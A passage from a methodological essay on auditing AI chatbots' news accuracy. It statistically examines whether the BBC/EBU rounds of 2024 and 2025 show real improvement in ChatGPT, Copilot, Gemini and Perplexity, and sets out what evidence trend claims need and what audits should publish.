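If the order has changed, auditors have to either rescore the whole series with the new judge or keep the old judge. Rescoring is often better even when only the origin seems to have moved, because it costs little and doesn't rely on a correction. At Sunkavalli's average price, rescoring 3,400 answers, about as many as in NewsGuard's 11 complete rounds, would cost around $14, though long answers and expensive judges would cost more. Auditors should first check that the new judge agrees well with the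 human labels, since rescoring makes the rounds comparable but doesn't make the marks correct. They should then publish the old and new series side by side.

If the new judge has lost its resolution, auditors should reject it for that task and prompt. They can try a different prompt, but must then repeat the whole check. Until a replacement passes, they can keep using the old judge if it is still available. Otherwise, people will have to score the answers.

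## Judging a published trend: the two BBC rounds

The BBC has twice tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on news questions. In December 2024 its journalists found *significant issues* in 51% of 362 answers. In May and June 2025 they found them in 37% of 237 answers, as part of an international study with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) presents the fall as an improvement, but NewsGuard reported that chatbots got worse between August 2024 and August 2025. How much of the 14-point fall came from better assistants?

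### What the BBC measured

In the 2025 round, journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and *editorialisation* (adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain). An issue was significant if it had a material effect on that aspect of the answer, for example an error that could mislead the reader. An answer counted towards the 37% if it had a significant issue on at least one criterion.

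The headline figure therefore measures much more than truthfulness. An answer with every fact right can still fail because its links lead to irrelevant pages. The accuracy rating is closest to what a truthfulness audit measures, and it improved less than the headline figure.

| Share of BBC answers with significant issues | December 2024 | May–June 2025 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 51% | 37% | 14 |
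| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 6 |
| Context | 22% | 13% | 9 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% | 9 |

BBC/EBU report sourcing results only for individual assistants. Refusals fell from 13 in 2024, 12 of them from Gemini, to one in 2025, from Copilot.

| | Accuracy issues | Sourcing issues | Context issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 46%, then 25% | About 47% both times | 36%, then 5% |
| Copilot | Improved | 27%, then 10% | About 24% both times |
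| ChatGPT | No improvement | Improved to 10–15% | Not given |
| Perplexity | No improvement | Improved to 10–15% | About 14% both times |

By 2025, each of the four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 20–29% of its answers. About half of Gemini's answers had an issue of some kind, compared with about a third for each of the others.

Gemini accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy and context. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, Gemini's 21-point fall in accuracy issues accounts for about 5 points of the 6-point fall in the average, and its fall in context issues accounts for about 8 of the 9 points. So "AI assistants became more accurate" would be a misleading summary even if nothing else had changed between the rounds.

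### Could the fall be luck?

For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{362} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{237}} = 0.041$$

or 4.1 percentage points. The 14-point fall is about 3.4 times that, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 22 points. For accuracy the standard error is 3.7 points, so the 6-point fall is only 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

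Both results are weaker than this because each question went to all four assistants, so the answers are clustered, as in NewsGuard's audits. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports 100 questions in the 2024 round. The 237 answers in the 2025 round must have come from about 60 questions. The table shows the size of each fall in standard errors for different correlations between answers to the same question.

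| Correlation | Any significant issue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The international study allows a rough guess at the correlation. It pooled answers from 22 broadcasters to the same 30 core questions. Leaving out sourcing, BBC/EBU list the six questions where significant issues were most common (38–48% of answers) and the six where they were least common (9–18%). If the rates for the other 18 questions were spread evenly in between, the correlation would be about 0.05. It is probably higher within the BBC, where the same journalist may have marked all four answers to a question.

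The answers are also clustered by journalist, because some journalists mark more strictly than others. Across the whole study, 271 journalists marked 3,062 answers, or about 11 each. If that average held for the BBC's 237 answers, only about 20 people marked them, and a few strict markers could noticeably raise the rate.

The overall fall probably isn't luck, but the fall in accuracy problems could easily be. Gemini's fall in accuracy problems, from 46% to 25%, is stronger evidence than the average fall across assistants. Gemini gave one answer per question, so its answers don't share questions, and with about 90 answers in 2024 and 59 in 2025, the fall is about 2.7 standard errors. Some of it may still be luck, because the assistant with the worst result in one round tends to look better in the next.

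### What else changed

BBC/EBU call the methodology "broadly similar" to that of the earlier round but list important differences. Some of these probably made the improvement look larger than it was, and others probably made it look smaller.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round | Probable effect on the reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Paid or enterprise for three assistants | Free for all four | Too small |
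| Refusals | 13 | 1 | Slightly too small |
| Timing of question choice | Closer to the test | Further ahead | Too large |
| Criteria | Seven | Five | Too large, if the 51% includes the dropped ones |
| Checks on significant issues | Not known to be the same | Editors reviewed all of them | Too large, if the earlier checks were lighter |
| Custom questions | None | About half of the answers | Unknown |
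| Definitions and briefing | Earlier versions | Revised versions | Unknown |

In 2024 the BBC used paid versions of three assistants: ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro. In 2025 it used the free versions, because most people do. Free versions are usually no better than paid ones, so the switch probably made the improvement look smaller than it was. The results by assistant are consistent with this. Gemini, the only assistant that didn't move from a paid account to a free one, had the largest gain in accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity had none. But Copilot improved despite the switch, and Gemini had the most room to improve.

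ChatGPT is the closest thing to a reference model here, because BBC/EBU list its model as GPT-4o in both rounds. If GPT-4o hadn't changed, its steady accuracy would suggest that the questions had not become much easier. That argument is weak because the account type changed and, with so few answers, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. ChatGPT also got better at sourcing, which suggests that either its search system or the test had changed even though the model's name had not.

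Coordinating 22 broadcasters took time, so the organisers had to settle the questions earlier than the BBC had done on its own. They say this made questions about rapidly developing stories less likely. They also preferred questions that the most broadcasters had covered, which gave the assistants more to draw on. Both probably made the test easier.

The results by question show roughly how large this effect could be. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" produced significant issues in 48% and 47% of answers. The six easiest questions, such as where Elon Musk is from, averaged about 15%. Swapping hard questions like those two for easy ones in a tenth of the test would lower the overall rate by about 3 points. To explain all 14 points this way, the BBC would have had to swap more than 40% of the test, which seems unlikely. Choosing questions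 early doesn't remove all the hard ones either, since the earthquake question was hard even though the earthquake had happened two months before the test.

**Custom questions.** Thirty core questions put to four assistants give about 120 answers, so almost half of the BBC's 237 came from questions it had added itself, for instance on the Birmingham bin strike. BBC/EBU included them to make the comparison more precise. Without them, the standard error of the overall difference would have been about 5.1 points instead of 4.1. But without separate rates for core and custom questions, readers can't tell whether the custom ones were harder. They could have been harder because a local story may have fewer good sources, or easier because the BBC covers Britain in depth and the assistants had access to its site.

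**Criteria and definitions.** The 2024 round had seven criteria, according to Digital Content Next. An answer fails if it has a significant issue on any of them, so dropping two, as the later round did, can only lower the failure rate or leave it unchanged. The BBC and EBU say they compared only indicators that both rounds measured in similar ways. But the 51% for 2024 is the same figure the BBC published in February 2025, so it may still include failures on the dropped criteria. About 185 answers failed in 2024, and the dropped criteria could explain the whole fall only if about 51 of those answers had no other significant issue. The BBC could check this in minutes by recalculating the 51% with only the shared criteria.

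The share of answers with accuracy issues also depends on how accuracy is defined. In the international results, 20% of answers had significant accuracy issues, counting errors in direct quotes. Without the separate rating for quotes, the published counts give 464 of 2,709 answers, or 17%. That 3-point difference is half the BBC's total fall in accuracy issues. Gemini has the lowest rate on the narrower measure, at 14%.

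Owen (2025) reported for the journalism site Nieman Lab that the reviewers in the BBC's earlier round were experts on the questions' topics. In 2025 the organisers gave journalists videos, written definitions and examples of minor and significant issues. They hid the assistants' names and told the journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, which limits hindsight. These are good precautions, but better instructions can also make reviewers stricter or more lenient.

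It is easier to tell which way the quality checks bias the results. In 2025 each broadcaster's team reviewed every significant issue to see whether the journalist had documented it and classified it correctly. BBC/EBU describe no equally thorough search for significant issues that the journalists had missed. Such a review mostly removes failures, so it lowers the failure rate. If the teams cleared one in ten failed answers, for example, a rate of 41% would become 37%.

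The BBC could measure most of this by having the 2025 journalists rescore old answers without knowing which round each answer came from. If they disagreed with the old marks on 20% of the answers, rescoring all 362 would estimate the change in severity to within about 5 percentage points either way. That would be a lot of work, because some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer. A random sample of 100 would take less work but widen the margin to about 9 points.

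The assistants refused almost no questions in 2025, so they may have answered some that Gemini would once have declined. Those questions may be harder than average, which would raise the 2025 failure rate. The effect on the total is small, though. If the 13 refusals in 2024 were in addition to the 362 answers, the failure rates for 2024 and 2025 are 53% and 37% when every refusal counts as a failure, and 49% and 37% when refusals count as acceptable.

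### How much of the 14 points to believe

No single change is likely to explain the fall, but several moderate ones together could. Suppose that the assistants stayed the same and the easier questions lowered the rate from 51% to 48%. If a tenth of the remaining failures concerned only the dropped criteria, the rate would fall to 43%. If the checks then removed a tenth of what was left, it would reach 39%, leaving 2 points to explain. The sizes of these effects are invented, and the move to free accounts would have raised the rate. But the assistants could have stayed the same even though the fall is 3.4 standard errors, because the test rules out only chance, and only if the answers are close to independent.

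The results for single criteria help here because dropping other criteria can't affect them. Gemini's context issues fell from 36% to 5%, a drop of about 5 standard errors, and problems with separating opinion from fact became rarer for all four assistants. Only a very large change in scoring or questions would produce all of that. So the assistants probably got better at answering the BBC's questions in some ways, though the improvement could be well below or above 14 points. The evidence that they became more truthful is much weaker.

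The number of BBC answers with no link to a specific source fell from 25 in 2024, mostly from Gemini, to one in 2025. Counting links is a more objective measure, so a change in reviewers' strictness can't explain the drop. But Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47%, so many of the new links apparently didn't support what Gemini had written.

BBC/EBU are careful in the detailed comparison, saying it can "at least give a sense of the overall direction of travel" and restricting it to the BBC because no other broadcaster had data from two rounds. The foreword is firmer and simply states that there have been improvements. The EBU press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), mentions "some improvements but still high levels of errors", which is about as much as the data can support.

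BBC/EBU also rightly refuse to compare the BBC's original 51% with the international figure of 45%. The 45% averages 23 sets of ratings in 14 languages, with rates from 26% to 67%. The BBC's own rate in that round was 37%, so comparing 51% with 45% would hide more than half of the BBC's fall by adding other broadcasters. They warn against ranking the countries too, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 core answers and may have applied the scale differently.

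News coverage was less cautious. DW, which took part in the study, reported that the broadcasters had used the same methodology as the BBC and found minor improvement. Readers would have had no reason to suspect that the accounts, questions and criteria had changed.

### No third round yet

In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there seems to have been no later round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU appeal in Geneva, still used the October 2025 figures.

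The NPR and NewsGuard test of July 2026 is newer but can't show whether the BBC's 37% has risen or fallen, because it covered only state propaganda and NPR scored the answers by its own rules. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots in that test spread the falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

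A third BBC round would face the same problem of changing products. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by 16 October 2025, before the study came out. The organisers could at least keep the free accounts, the five criteria and the schedule for choosing questions. Some core questions, such as whether Türkiye is in the EU, have answers that rarely change and would make good anchors if BBC/EBU had not published them.

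### Wording that the evidence permits

Claims about a trend range from descriptions of one test to statements about a model. The table lists the evidence each one needs, using a rise in falsehoods as the example. A claim of improvement needs the same evidence.

| Wording | Evidence required | Findings that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "This share of answers failed on these questions this month" | Saved answers, written scoring rules, and a count of refusals and exclusions | Other scorers get a clearly different total with the same rules, or the answer key is wrong |
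| "The failure rate rose by more than chance" | Results for each question in both rounds, and a margin of error that allows for clustering | The margin includes zero, or the rise depends on which two rounds the auditors picked |
| "Users met more falsehoods on comparable topics" | New questions chosen by the same rule, with the same mix of topics, claim ages and prompt styles; the default product under ordinary conditions; old answers rescored by the current scorers | The rise disappears after rescoring, or the selection of questions or type of account changed |
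| "The chatbot became less truthful, not just the test harder" | All of the above, plus stable anchor items or several reference models | The reference models' scores fell as much, or a few drifting anchors account for the change |
| "This version is less truthful than the last" | Both versions tested on the same items in the same week with the same settings, several tries per prompt, blind scoring, and true claims as well as false ones | The paired difference is within chance, it vanishes when auditors reword the items, or only the default answer changed |
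| "AI chatbots in general are becoming less truthful" | Several rounds with a fixed panel, a wide range of topics, and results for each chatbot | One chatbot or topic accounts for the rise, or an equally sound audit finds the opposite |

For the last three wordings, auditors also need to state how they count non-responses. If the verdict depends on that choice, they should report the separate rates instead.

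The BBC's comparison supports the second wording, with "fell" in place of "rose", for significant issues of any kind, but not for accuracy. It also doesn't support the claim about users, even apart from the changes between rounds. For the test, the BBC asked the assistants to use BBC articles where possible and opened its site to them. Ordinary users don't usually make that request, and many broadcasters normally try to block the assistants from their sites. Both conditions applied in both rounds, so they don't explain the fall, but the fall was measured only under those conditions.

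A fair one-sentence summary would be that, on questions chosen by the BBC, fewer answers had serious problems in mid-2025 than in December 2024, but the test had changed and accuracy may not have improved. A headline writer will probably shorten this to "AI assistants have improved". Auditors can reduce the harm by putting the qualification in the same sentence as the percentage, not in an appendix.

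### What an audit should publish

BBC/EBU publish more than most. Their report includes the rating questions, the test dates, the account types, the number of excluded answers and the counts of each rating by assistant. Those counts are what made it possible to calculate the 17% for accuracy without quotes. To let others check a trend, an audit should also publish:

- **One row per answer**, with the question, chatbot, version, date, coded name of the scorer and mark on every criterion. Outsiders could then measure the clustering directly and recalculate the 2024 rate with the shared criteria.
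- **All the questions from both rounds**, except anchors still in use, with the date and rule by which the auditors chose them.
- **A list of every change to the instrument.** When a definition changes, the auditors should report at least one round under both the old and the new one.
- **The marks before and after quality checks**, so that readers can see how many failures the checks removed or added.
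- **The results of rescoring and linking**, including any anchors that drifted. If the auditors did neither, they should say so next to the trend.
- **The analysis plan**, written before the test, with the main measure, the treatment of refusals and the smallest change the audit could reliably detect.

Auditors may have to delay publishing some of this, because saved answers can contain copyrighted text and scorers may not want their names linked to their marks. Auditors can replace the names with codes, publish the marks, and give researchers the full answers on request. A small newsroom that can't manage the whole list should start with the file that has one row per answer, because others can use it to do most of the remaining checks. It should also keep the full answers, because later auditors won't be able to query the December 2024 version of a chatbot.
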